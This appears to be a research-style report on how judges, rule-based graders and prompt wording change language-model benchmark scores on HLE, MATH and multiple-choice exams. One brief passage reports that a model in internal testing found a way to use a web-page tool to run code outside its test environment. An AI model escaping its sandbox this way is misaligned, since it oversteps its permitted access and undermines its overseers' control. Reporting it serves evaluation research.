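| Scores compared | Gap in points | Other known or likely differences | Rejected answers the other judge must accept |
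|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5: 24.37% and 51.8% | 27.4 | tools | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6: 34.44% and 40.0% | 5.6 | possibly effort | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731: 33.8% and 37.8% | 4.0 | unknown | 6.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: 55.5% and 59.0% | 3.5 | safeguards, question set, time limit | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: 44.4% and 45.90% | 1.5 | question count | 2.7% |

The judge cannot be the main cause of Kimi K2.5's gap, because no competent judge with a reference answer would accept a third of the answers that another had rejected. The same reasoning applies to the lowest published score for Claude Opus 4.6, the 18.6% in LayerLens' *Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam*. For grading alone to lower Scale's 34.44% to 18.6%, a judge would have to reject 46% of the answers that o3-mini accepted. Less reasoning time or a tight output limit is a more likely cause.

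For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, allowing for the known differences makes the unexplained gap slightly larger. Artificial Analysis used only text questions, which should have raised its score by a point or two if the model handles images about as well as Kimi does. The safeguards should have lowered it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the HLE questions in an earlier test by Artificial Analysis. If those questions were typical, handing them to Opus 4.8, which scores 49.8% without tools against Mythos 5's 59.0%, would lower the score by only 0.8 points. On this estimate, Artificial Analysis should have found about 60%, which leaves 4 to 5 points unexplained.

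The judge might account for some of that, but two other causes are at least as plausible. Anthropic warns that outsiders cannot reproduce its no-tools scores through its public interface, because the model needs more than the permitted hour on some problems. Mythos 5 may also be far ahead of Opus 4.8 on the refused questions. If Mythos 5 would have answered 80% of them correctly and Opus 4.8 only 40%, the safeguards would lower the score by 3.6 points. Artificial Analysis's own figure has also risen, from 53% in the earlier test to 55.5%, with no explanation on its leaderboard.

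For Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4o would have to accept 8.5% of the answers that o3-mini rejected. That seems high, since GPT-4o marked only 3.3% of its own answers correct in the original HLE study. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to recognise, but the effort setting is a simpler explanation, because Alibaba lists the model at maximum effort, while Scale lists it only as thinking.

The DeepSeek scores make GPT-4o's leniency an even weaker explanation. A lenient judge would raise both of Alibaba's figures, but Alibaba's score for DeepSeek's model is 4 points below DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek could have used an even more lenient judge, or Alibaba could have run the model at a lower effort.

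Random variation in the model's answers could explain the small gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's two scores, but the small gap doesn't show that the two judges agree. If Google used a stricter judge and also gave the model more time to reason, the two effects could have cancelled out.

In the first table, no two scores from different testers are known to differ only in the judge used. A gap between published scores is the sum of several effects, and readers can't work out the size of each effect from the scores alone.

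### When scores from different judges share a table

Companies often put their own results beside figures copied from competitors. In the *Qwen3.8-Omni* table, Claude Opus 4.6 leads Alibaba's new model by 40.0% to 36.5%. If Scale's score of 34.44% for Opus 4.6 replaced the 40.0%, Opus 4.6 would trail by about 2 points. The ranking therefore depends on which published score for Opus 4.6 the reader uses, and neither comparison is like for like.

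The figures for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Anthropic's system card also come from those models' developers. Without tools, Mythos 5 leads Gemini by 14.6 points, which is more than any plausible difference between judges could account for. Opus 4.8 leads Gemini by 5.4 points, and a lenient judge could account for about half of that.

Comparisons within one company are more reliable but can still be unfair. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge both Mythos 5 and an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. With tools, Mythos Preview scored 64.7% and Mythos 5 scored 64.5%. But according to an online summary of the earlier model's system card, Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens (fragments of text) and condense its earlier work to free up space. Mythos 5 was limited to 1 million tokens and could not condense its work. The 0.2-point difference is therefore poor evidence that the newer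 model is no better.

For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the same judge but restricted the tool that opens web pages, after a model in internal testing found a way to use it to run code outside its test environment. The company also assigned the transcript review to Claude Opus 5. With-tools scores from before and after these changes may differ for reasons other than the model or the judge.

### Re-grading the same responses

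No one appears to have published a study that re-grades enough HLE responses to measure the judge's effect, although smaller comparisons may exist in code repositories or company posts. A close parallel is *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026), which compares two judges on Omni-MATH-2, a set of competition mathematics problems.

Anthropic cites a finding from the developers of DRACO, a test of long research reports, that changing the judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing how the systems rank. The shift on HLE is probably much smaller, because DRACO's judges decide whether a report meets criteria written by experts, which leaves far more room for opinion than matching a short answer.

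Stanford's AIMS Lab hosts a collection of answers from 19 systems to 1,792 HLE questions, each answer marked right or wrong. It contains roughly 13,000 responses, about 39% of the possible combinations of system and question. Researchers could have a second judge grade these responses after obtaining the questions from HLE's makers, who restrict redistribution. The collection would be enough for a pilot study, but the systems did not all answer the same questions, some responses cite web pages, and two systems have an accuracy of exactly zero, which suggests missing or faulty data.

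A better study would collect new responses to the 2,500 questions from five models of different makers and strengths, using the official test prompt and no tools. Three judges, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, would grade the same 12,500 responses with the official judge prompt. Each judge should grade every response twice, because a judge whose verdicts vary between runs will also differ from other judges by chance. A further round with one judge and a different judge prompt would measure the effect of the wording.

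For each model, only the responses on which two judges disagree can change the score. If the first judge alone accepts *a* responses and the second alone accepts *b*, the scores on HLE's 2,500 questions differ by (*a* − *b*)/2,500. Suppose the judges agree on 96% of the responses and disagree on the other 100. If the first judge alone accepts 70 of those and the second alone accepts 30, the scores differ by 1.6 points, with a sampling error of about ±0.8, but if each accepts 50, the scores are identical. An agreement rate of 96% therefore only limits the difference to at most 4 points, so a study should report both the agreement rate and the score difference.

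With 200 responses and the same rate of disagreement, the judges would disagree on only eight, and the sampling error would be about ±2.8 points, nearly as large as the whole effect one might expect. A sample of this size would be enough to detect a broken judge but too small to show whether two good ones were interchangeable.

To see whether a different judge changes the ranking, the researchers would compare how much each model's score shifts. If replacing o3-mini with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge raised the score of Anthropic's model by 2 points and that of Google's by half a point, the gap between them would change by 1.5 points, which could reverse a close result.

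The multiple-choice questions are a useful check because judges should almost never disagree about a letter. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson graded 513 of these questions with rules that looked for the chosen letter instead of a judge. The rules found no answer in 8.2% of responses, mostly because the model had returned nothing, refused or failed to run. If two judges often disagreed on these questions, the likely cause would be how empty or unclear responses were handled, which the evaluator could fix without changing the judge.

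To determine which judge is right when two disagree, subject experts would have to mark the disputed responses without knowing which model wrote them or how each judge ruled. At 100 disputes per model, that is about 500 responses for each pair of judges. The experts should also mark a random sample of the undisputed responses, because two judges can make the same mistake, and comparing their grades would not detect it.

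## Mathematics scored by rules: the Open LLM Leaderboard and the Qwen3 models

Evaluators have measured how much mathematics scores depend on the grader, which is usually rule-based. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company replaced the grader for a public leaderboard and re-evaluated 3,751 models. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) reports that three graders gave the same responses from one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models scores of 18.55%, 78.15% and 96.35%.

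### The old leaderboard grader

The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked openly available models on several tests, including MATH-Hard, which consisted of the 1,324 hardest problems in the MATH collection. The MATH-Hard prompt included five solved examples, and the model had to end its own solution as they did, with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct."

The grader searched the response for this sentence and extracted the text in place of [ANSWER]. It passed that text to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, which tried to turn it into a mathematical expression. The grader then compared the expression with the reference answer. A failure at any step counted as a wrong answer.

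Correct answers were marked wrong at every step. A response ending "the sum of the infinite geometric series is 7/9" got no credit because it lacked the required sentence. Responses that put the answer in `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around a result, also got no credit.

Other responses used the right sentence, but SymPy misread the answer. From the equation of a plane, 2*x* + 4*y* + *z* − 19 = 0, it kept only the 0. It could not read "100%", a matrix or a union of two intervals. In the comparison step, the grader failed to match 0.333333 with 1/3 and "*k* = 1" with 1.

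### How Math-Verify compares answers

Math-Verify, the replacement, follows the same three steps with more flexible rules. According to Hugging Face's documentation, it extracts the answer with a ranked list of patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches several passages, it tries the last one first. It keeps the first match it can convert into a SymPy expression, so the response doesn't need a fixed closing sentence.

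The program first removes boxes, units and stray spaces and repairs common LaTeX mistakes, such as `\frac13` for 1/3. It then uses a grammar to break the formula into its parts and convert it into a form it can calculate with. For example, `\frac{7}{9}` becomes the number 7/9.

The program starts with the simplest tests, checking whether the two texts are identical after cleaning or differ only in order, like *a* + *b* and *b* + *a*. It compares numbers to a set precision, so it accepts 0.333333 for 1/3. It can also subtract one expression from the other and simplify the result, so 2√2 and √8 match because their difference is zero. It compares sets element by element and matrices entry by entry, and it treats *a* < 2 and 2 > *a* as the same statement.

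Math-Verify can accept a wrong answer because it is algebraically equal to the correct one. If a problem asks for the factors of *x*² − 2*x* + 1, the correct answer is (*x* − 1)², but a model could repeat the original expression and be marked correct. Math-Verify also removes units, so it treats "10 cm" as 10 and can't distinguish it from 10 m.

### Which models gained

With Math-Verify, the average model on the leaderboard was credited with solving 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 points. The largest average gains were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), and a few models gained nearly 90 points on these subsets. Hugging Face thinks the gains were largest there because the answers are often sets or matrices.

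Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled because these models usually put their answers in a box. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the MATH-Hard ranking, with Qwen derivatives just below. On the overall leaderboard, which also covers other subjects, the top four stayed the same, but many models rose 200 places or more.

The ranks changed because the old grader made many more mistakes with some models than with others. It had accepted just over a third as many of DeepSeek's answers as Math-Verify did, so DeepSeek's results nearly tripled under Math-Verify. Models with extra training in mathematics often learn to box their answers, so the old grader probably penalised some of the best mathematical models most.

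Hugging Face does not say whether it re-graded stored responses or generated new ones. This hardly affects the average gain, because random variation would largely cancel out over thousands of models, but it makes an individual model's gain less certain.

The announcement also reports no human check of the newly accepted answers, some of which could be wrong. Math-Verify's documentation calls it the most accurate grader, citing scores of 0.0802 for EleutherAI's grader, 0.1288 for Qwen's and 0.1328 for Math-Verify. These appear to be the benchmark scores that the graders assigned. If so, a higher score only means that the grader accepted more answers, and one that accepted every answer, right or wrong, would score 1.

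Still, most of the gain is probably real, because the examples Hugging Face published are plainly correct answers and rule-based graders rarely accept wrong ones. Math-Verify also rejects some correct answers. When Xin tested it on rewritten answers, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the better of its two configurations.

### Three graders, one set of Qwen3 responses

*Scorer Choice* covers two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in "thinking" mode, where they reason at length before answering. The test prompt asked for a last line beginning with "Answer:", but the models had been trained to box their answers, and many responses had the box without that line.

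The researchers collected eight responses to each problem in MATH-500 and in two years of the AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year. They gave all the responses to three graders:

- The strict grader looks for "Answer:" in the last 300 characters and compares what follows with the reference answer as text, after standardising a fixed list of notations.
- The fallback grader does the same, but if it finds no "Answer:" it looks for `\boxed{}`.
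- Math-Verify searches the whole response and compares the answers algebraically.

| Model and exam | Strict grader | With box fallback | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 65.42% | 66.67% |
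| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 68.75% | 70.42% |

The responses are the same in every column, so the grader caused all of the differences. Suppose the reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}` and a response ends with `\boxed{0.5}`. The strict grader finds no "Answer:" and gives no mark. The fallback grader extracts 0.5 from the box but also gives no mark, because the text "0.5" doesn't match `\frac{1}{2}`. Math-Verify converts both into numbers, finds them equal and gives the mark.

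If the box had contained `\frac{1}{2}`, the fallback grader would also have accepted it. Math-Verify is sometimes stricter than the other two graders. If the correct answer is the word "north" and the response ends with "Answer: north", only Math-Verify rejects it, because its default patterns cannot extract a plain word.

For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, reading the answer from the box added 59.6 points, and switching to Math-Verify added another 18.2. *Scorer Choice* attributes the 18.2 points to algebraic comparison. Math-Verify also extracts answers differently, which could also have contributed, but the AIME results support the paper's explanation. The same switch added only 1.3 to 3.3 points on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and leave little room for differences in notation.

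The choice of grader also changes which model looks better on MATH-500. The 14B model leads by 16.5 points under the strict grader, but the 8B model leads by 6.4 with the box fallback and by 1.8 under Math-Verify. The 16.5-point gap mostly reflects how often each model wrote "Answer:", and the 1.8-point gap is small enough to be chance.

### Asking for a different format

*Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, an earlier study by the same group (Sang, Xu and colleagues), tested four Qwen3 models without thinking mode, using three versions of the prompt. One asked for a boxed answer, one asked for an "Answer:" line, and one contained only the problem. The group collected 16 responses per problem, and graded the "Answer:" responses with the strict grader and the others with a grader that reads the box.

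The last three columns of the table combine MATH-500 and both AIME years, for a total of 560 problems. The total loss is the drop in score from the box prompt to the "Answer:" prompt, calculated from the published scores. The extraction loss is the share of responses with a correct boxed answer that the strict grader did not find.

| Model | MATH-500, box prompt | MATH-500, no format | MATH-500, "Answer:" prompt | Total loss (points) | Extraction loss | Remaining loss |
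|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 81.0% | 78.9% | 39.1% | 39.1 | 18.1 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 78.7% | 60.4% | 19.1 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 82.3% | 52.9% | 28.6 | 3.9 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 80.8% | 52.8% | 27.7 | 2.7 | 25.0 |

Asking the models to box their answers made little difference, since they do so anyway. Asking for "Answer:" lowered their MATH-500 scores by 20 to 42 points. The smallest model often boxed its answer despite this instruction, which explains almost half of its loss. The larger models followed the instruction more often, so extraction explains only about a tenth of Qwen3-32B's loss.

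Sang and colleagues suggest that the instruction made the models reason worse, which would explain the remaining loss. But the strict grader may also have rejected some correct answers on the "Answer:" line for their notation, because it requires an exact match, while the grader that reads the box accepts some equivalent notations.

Notation can't explain much of the loss on the AIME, where Qwen3-32B's score fell from 26.0% to 17.5% on the 2024 problems and from 20.8% to 5.6% on the 2025 problems. The model's extraction failures could explain these drops only if almost half of them were on the AIME, which contributed only 11% of the responses. The instruction therefore probably made the answers worse, though the experiment does not show why. Grading the responses to all three prompts with the same grader would give a better estimate of this effect.

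The "Answer:" instruction may lower scores only for models that answer without thinking first. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B received nearly the same instruction and still scored 96.35% on MATH-500 under Math-Verify, so the instruction can't have lowered its score there by more than 3.65 points.

Even with the box prompt, the four models scored 4 to 7 points below Alibaba's own MATH-500 figures. Sang and colleagues mention that Alibaba averaged 64 responses per problem, while they averaged 16. Averaging more responses reduces random variation but wouldn't raise all four scores, so another difference in the setup is a more likely explanation for the gap.

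### When training teaches the format

Developers often use the same kind of grader to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a grader marks the attempts, and training makes responses like the accepted ones more likely. If the grader accepts only one format, the model can score higher by learning that format, without solving any more problems.

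Training can therefore raise a score by increasing either the model's true accuracy or the share of its correct answers that the grader accepts. A developer who sees only the score can't tell which rose.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, separated the two on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They graded the same responses, from before and after training, with both Math-Verify and a strict grader that accepted only an answer after the marker "####".

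| Model and test prompt | Strict grader, before | Strict grader, after | Gain under Math-Verify (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original prompt | 11.1% | 75.4% | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reworded prompt | 54.4% | 74.5% | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompt with one example | 55.5% | 72.3% | +4.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, original prompt | 10.2% | 41.5% | +4.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B, original prompt | 65.6% | 85.4% | +3.8 |
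| Qwen2.5-7B, original prompt | 77.7% | 91.6% | 0.0 |

With the original prompt, training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 64.3 points under the strict grader, but by only 4.6 points under a more lenient version that takes the last number in the response when the marker is missing. The other 59.7 points came from answers that the strict grader could not extract before training. At that stage, the model scored 11.1% under the strict grader, although by the lenient count it already solved at least 70.8% of the problems.

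Rewording the prompt raised the untrained model's strict score by 43 points. Training raised the Math-Verify score by about 4 points with every prompt, which suggests that it improved the answers slightly. Chang and colleagues also had people check responses in three settings, and in each one the gain in the strict score was larger than the gain in correct answers.

The learned format can put a model at a disadvantage when another evaluator requires a different one. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B put an answer after "####" in 95.45% of its responses when asked to. Chang and colleagues then trained it five times with a grader that required answers in a box. In four of the five runs, the rate of "####" answers fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and nearly all the responses without the marker used a box instead.

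Training can change a model's score by changing its formatting, even when the training doesn't reward correct answers. *Scorer Choice* tests CRISP, an earlier method from the same researchers that shortens a model's responses by training it to imitate its own more concise ones. CRISP uses no answer key. After training, Qwen3-8B wrote less LaTeX and followed the "Answer:" instruction more often. Its MATH-500 score rose by 66.4 points under the strict grader and by 7.6 with the box fallback, but fell by 3.4 under Math-Verify.

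Much of that fall was also a grading error, because Math-Verify failed to extract answers from some of the plain "Answer:" lines. When the researchers added a second search for those lines, the trained model's score rose from 93.00% to 96.23%, almost the same as the 96.35% before training. This combined grader accepts a response if either search finds a correct answer, so a response that gives two different answers can be marked correct even if one of them is wrong.

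### How much of the gain is real?

Training can also improve the reasoning itself. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that brief training mainly taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to use the required answer tags. When they continued for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to stop, accuracy measured regardless of answer format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The published rates are all multiples of 1/120, so the test probably had 120 problems. The gain would then be 13 problems, with a wide margin of error.

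*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) examined four 7-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning and then released. Lyu tested whether the models had also improved on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with graders copied from public code, but only 4.0 points when a grader also read answers stated outside a box in the same responses. Formatting therefore accounted for 82% of the original gain, or 77% when language models read a sample of the responses instead.

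Formatting's share of the gain depends on the model and the grader. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained by a different method, formatting accounted for only 2.1% of the gain, and the margin of error included zero. On mathematics problems with written answers, the models already boxed nearly all their answers before training, and graders that read the box showed almost no formatting gain. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied some graders to exams that the graders' makers had not used them for, so the 82% figure does not describe the developers' published gains.

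### The dispute over baselines

In a May 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned the gains reported in seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's baseline, the model's score before reinforcement learning, with official figures or scores from an independent study. Most of the papers' baselines were much lower, and in several cases even the trained model scored below the official or independent figure. Besides answer formats and extraction, they list sampling temperature, output limits and a lack of examples in the prompt as possible causes, so grading may explain only part of the gap.

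One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when it was trained with random rewards. The paper's baseline was 49.4%, according to Graphcore Research's summary, compared with 64.3% in the independent evaluation. The table compares the trained models' scores with both baselines, using the gains reported in the paper's first version.

| What the training rewarded | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% (points) | Gain over 64.3% (points) |
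|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer in a box | 65.8% | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| Random responses | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Only incorrect answers | 74.0% | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| Correct answers | 78.2% | 28.8 | 13.9 |

Measured against the higher baseline, rewarding the box raises the score by almost nothing, and rewarding correct answers raises it by about half as much as the paper reported. But the last column mixes two evaluation setups. The 64.3% baseline comes from a different prompt and procedure, which might also have raised the trained models' scores. If it had raised them by the same 15 points, the original gains would be right. Chandak and colleagues could not settle this from published scores, and they asked researchers to release their trained models and individual responses. The essay is therefore strong evidence that the baselines were unreliable, but weaker evidence about how much each method improved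 its model.

The Spurious Rewards team's follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, is the closest thing to a reply. The team reports that its results held up with several prompts, which answers the suspicion that they depended on one badly chosen prompt. But the team also found that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. This supports the essay's main point, because nonsense text can't have taught the model any mathematics, yet it adds nearly as much as training with random rewards.

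The version of *Spurious Rewards* accepted at ICML 2026 keeps the main result, with gains of 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. It attributes the gain from random rewards to a side effect of the training algorithm, which can strengthen behaviors the model already had.

Another of the seven papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem and raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 74.0%. In a control, the researchers replaced the problem's correct answer, 12.8, with 929725, a number the model would hardly ever produce, and the score still reached 64.4%. About 28 of the 38 points gained therefore didn't require the correct answer. Formatting probably explains much of this 28-point gain, since Lyu notes that a reward for format alone recovered most of the paper's improvement.

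Memorisation is another possible explanation for the MATH-500 gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that Qwen2.5 models' results on this benchmark may be unreliable because the models had seen the problems before. The researchers generated new arithmetic problems and found that accurate rewards steadily improved performance beyond the untrained model's limits, but random and incorrect rewards did not. Better formatting probably doesn't explain all of the MATH-500 gains, because it should also help on new problems unless the model already formatted those answers well.

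### Rules first, then a judge

Some researchers now score the easy cases with rules and the rest with a judge model. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes this procedure for MATH-500 and AIME 2026, where a language model compares the answers that Math-Verify can't resolve.

*StudyBench* (2026) shows how much the second step can change a score. Of 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B, rules accepted 739, or 11.0%. A DeepSeek model then reviewed the rejected answers and accepted another 1,753, which raised the total to 37.1%. The study treats all 1,753 as correct, but even if a tenth were wrong, the score would still be 34.5%, more than three times the score under rules alone. The judge reviews only rejected answers, so it can raise a score but not lower it, and wrong answers that the rules accept still count as correct.

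*StudyBench* uses only the rules as a training reward and keeps the judge for the leaderboard. A model can still learn the format that the rules accept, but this should affect its published score less, since the judge can accept correct answers in other formats.

Readers can account for such effects only if researchers disclose how they graded. *Scorer Choice* recommends naming the prompt, extraction rule, comparison method and software version, because "we used math_verify" can refer to several configurations. However, *MGE-PO* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement learning method for mathematics, acknowledges that it has no record of its prompt templates, grader versions or extraction rules.

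## Multiple-choice exams: prompt wording or extraction rule?

On a multiple-choice exam the grader only has to find a letter, so the notation problems that arise in grading mathematics mostly disappear. Scores still change when an evaluator rewrites the prompt, and researchers disagree about why. Some think rephrasing the instructions or relabelling the options leads models to choose different answers. Others think models mostly choose the same answers but express them differently, and rigid grading methods miss some of them.

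If the prompt's wording changes the model's answers, a score from one prompt is only one value from a range, and evaluators should test several prompts. If the grader causes the differences in scores instead, a better grader should be enough.

### Large swings in older models

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested 53 tasks in which a model picks from a fixed set of answers. They changed only the prompt's formatting, such as capital letters, line breaks, the separator after a word like "Answer", and the numbering of the options. For each task, they drew ten formats at random and recorded the gap between the best and worst scores.

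The median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points for the open models tested, and the largest was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Such a gap is much larger than the usual difference between two formats. If the ten scores follow a normal distribution, the gap averages about three standard deviations, so 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5.

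Changing the format could also reverse which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other model led by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals.

For most of these scores, Sclar and colleagues looked at the probability the language model assigned to each possible next piece of text, and counted the valid answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. The model wrote no response, so there was nothing for an extraction rule to misread. But a model that would naturally begin with "The answer is B" gives most of its probability to "The", and the small amounts left for A, B, C and D may be a poor guide to which option it would have chosen. When the researchers instead checked whether the model's output began with the correct answer, the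 gaps were even larger.

### Twelve templates and a judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this kind of scoring had created much of the apparent sensitivity. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of their six benchmarks are multiple-choice: GPQA-Diamond, the grade-school science exam ARC-Challenge, and OpenbookQA, which combines science facts with common sense.

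GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts to produce twelve templates for these exams. The exam question is the same in every template, but some templates label the options with letters and others with numbers. One has the model reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice, and another ends with "Response:".

The researchers scored the open models in two ways. They compared the probabilities of the answer options, as Sclar and colleagues had done, and they had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the models' written answers against the reference answer. On ARC-Challenge, the scores of Google's Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini judged its written answers, Gemma-2-9B averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

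Guessing would give a score of about 25% on questions with four options. Gemma-2 wrote the correct answer to about nine in ten questions with every template, but probability scoring failed to detect this ability when the template did not lead naturally to a bare letter or number.

Hua and colleagues also state that Gemma-2's accuracy still varied by 17 points under the judge. That cannot be right, because twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points can span at most about 2.5 points. The true range was probably 1.7 points.

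The table shows how similar the ranking of the models was from one template to another. A rank correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order under both templates, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. With four models, swapping two models next to each other in the ranking gives 0.8.

| Exam | Option probabilities, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
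|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The correlations in the last column are high partly because they include the commercial models. If these always finish ahead of the open models, the correlation is high even when the open models change places. The middle column is the fair comparison, and it still shows considerable changes in ranking on GPQA-Diamond. The four open models may score so close together on such a hard exam that a few changed answers reorder them.

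The improvement is unlikely to come from newer models being more robust, because the researchers also found it in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a close relative of the models in the 2023 study. With the judge, the standard deviation of its scores across prompts fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its average score rose from 37% to 56%.

However, changing the scoring method also changed what the models did. They wrote full responses for the judge but nothing under probability scoring. The multiple-choice results therefore show that option probabilities are unreliable, but not that rules misread written answers. Two of the other benchmarks come closer to testing that, because the rules and the judge were both applied to written answers. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the rank correlation was 0.59 with a rule that counts shared words and 0.87 with the judge. On MATH, where the rules could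 simplify and compare formulas, they were as stable as the judge, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for both.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, reached a less comforting conclusion. They made 15 kinds of change to the questions of six multiple-choice exams, including GPQA, ARC and MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects:

- Six altered the words, for example with typos, deleted function words or extra spaces.
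- Three padded the prompt at both ends with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks.
- Three added material, such as a persona or an emotional appeal.
- Three paraphrased the question.

The changes should not affect the correct answer. GPT-5 checked 2,400 altered questions from the four riskiest kinds of change and found that only five had lost important information. Its verdicts agreed with those of human experts in 94% of cases. Some changes are severe, though. The default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of being altered.

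In the March 2026 version, the researchers scored six open models by option probabilities, the method Hua and colleagues had criticised. They told GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to reply with only a letter. A single change altered the open models' ranking in 63% of cases, but that includes swaps between models a fraction of a point apart.

In a revision of October 2026, the open models instead wrote their answers, and a program extracted the chosen option from an answer tag. The table compares the measured sensitivity in the two versions for prompts without solved examples, with the March figure first in each pair. A negative loss is a gain. The October averages for each group of changes were calculated from the published scores for the individual changes.

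| Model | Score on original questions (%) | Loss from altered words (points) | Loss from padding | Loss from paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 → 81.5 | 2.0 → 2.5 | 6.4 → 4.0 | −1.1 → 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7 → 78.5 | 1.6 → 2.7 | 3.4 → 6.0 | −1.8 → 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 → 75.7 | 1.6 → 3.5 | 5.4 → 3.5 | 0.1 → 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.4 → 66.4 | 3.4 → 3.8 | 3.7 → 3.2 | −0.8 → 0.8 |
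| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2 → 64.7 | 3.4 → 3.7 | 3.9 → 8.3 | −0.8 → −2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 → 43.5 | 4.3 → 5.8 | 2.4 → 9.5 | 0.2 → −2.6 |

The new method raised the Qwen models' scores by 27 to 30 points, a far larger effect than any group of changes to the questions had. But those changes still lowered scores. Altering words lowered every model's average score by slightly more than before, though the effect varied widely with the type of alteration. Typos alone lowered the six models' scores by 7 to 9 points, while extra spaces around punctuation lowered them by about 1 point or less.

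The losses from padding are harder to interpret because a rule that looks for a tag can miss answers. When the prompt included solved examples, padding it with quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing would score roughly 20% to 25% on most of these exams, so confusion alone would not normally explain a score of 10.7%. The program probably found no valid answer in many of the responses.

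Another experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5, avoids this problem because it left out every question on which extraction had failed. Typos, deleted function words and extra spaces still lowered the model's accuracy by 2.8 points when it answered directly and by 2.4 when it reasoned first. On a programming test, the responses showed that models had copied split words from the prompt into their code, which then failed to run.

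GPT-5 lost between 3.6 and 9.3 points under every change except padding, including 3.7 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation. It also lost about 5 points under paraphrasing, which hardly affected Claude. A loss this uniform might reflect some other difference between the runs on the original and altered questions. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so their results cannot show whether it does.

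### Do the two studies disagree?

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they changed different things. Hua and colleagues rewrote the instructions and left the question intact, while Romanou and colleagues mostly damaged the question or added text to it. Their methods were most similar when they paraphrased, although one paraphrased the instructions and the other the question. Both found that paraphrasing had small average effects, except for GPT-5.

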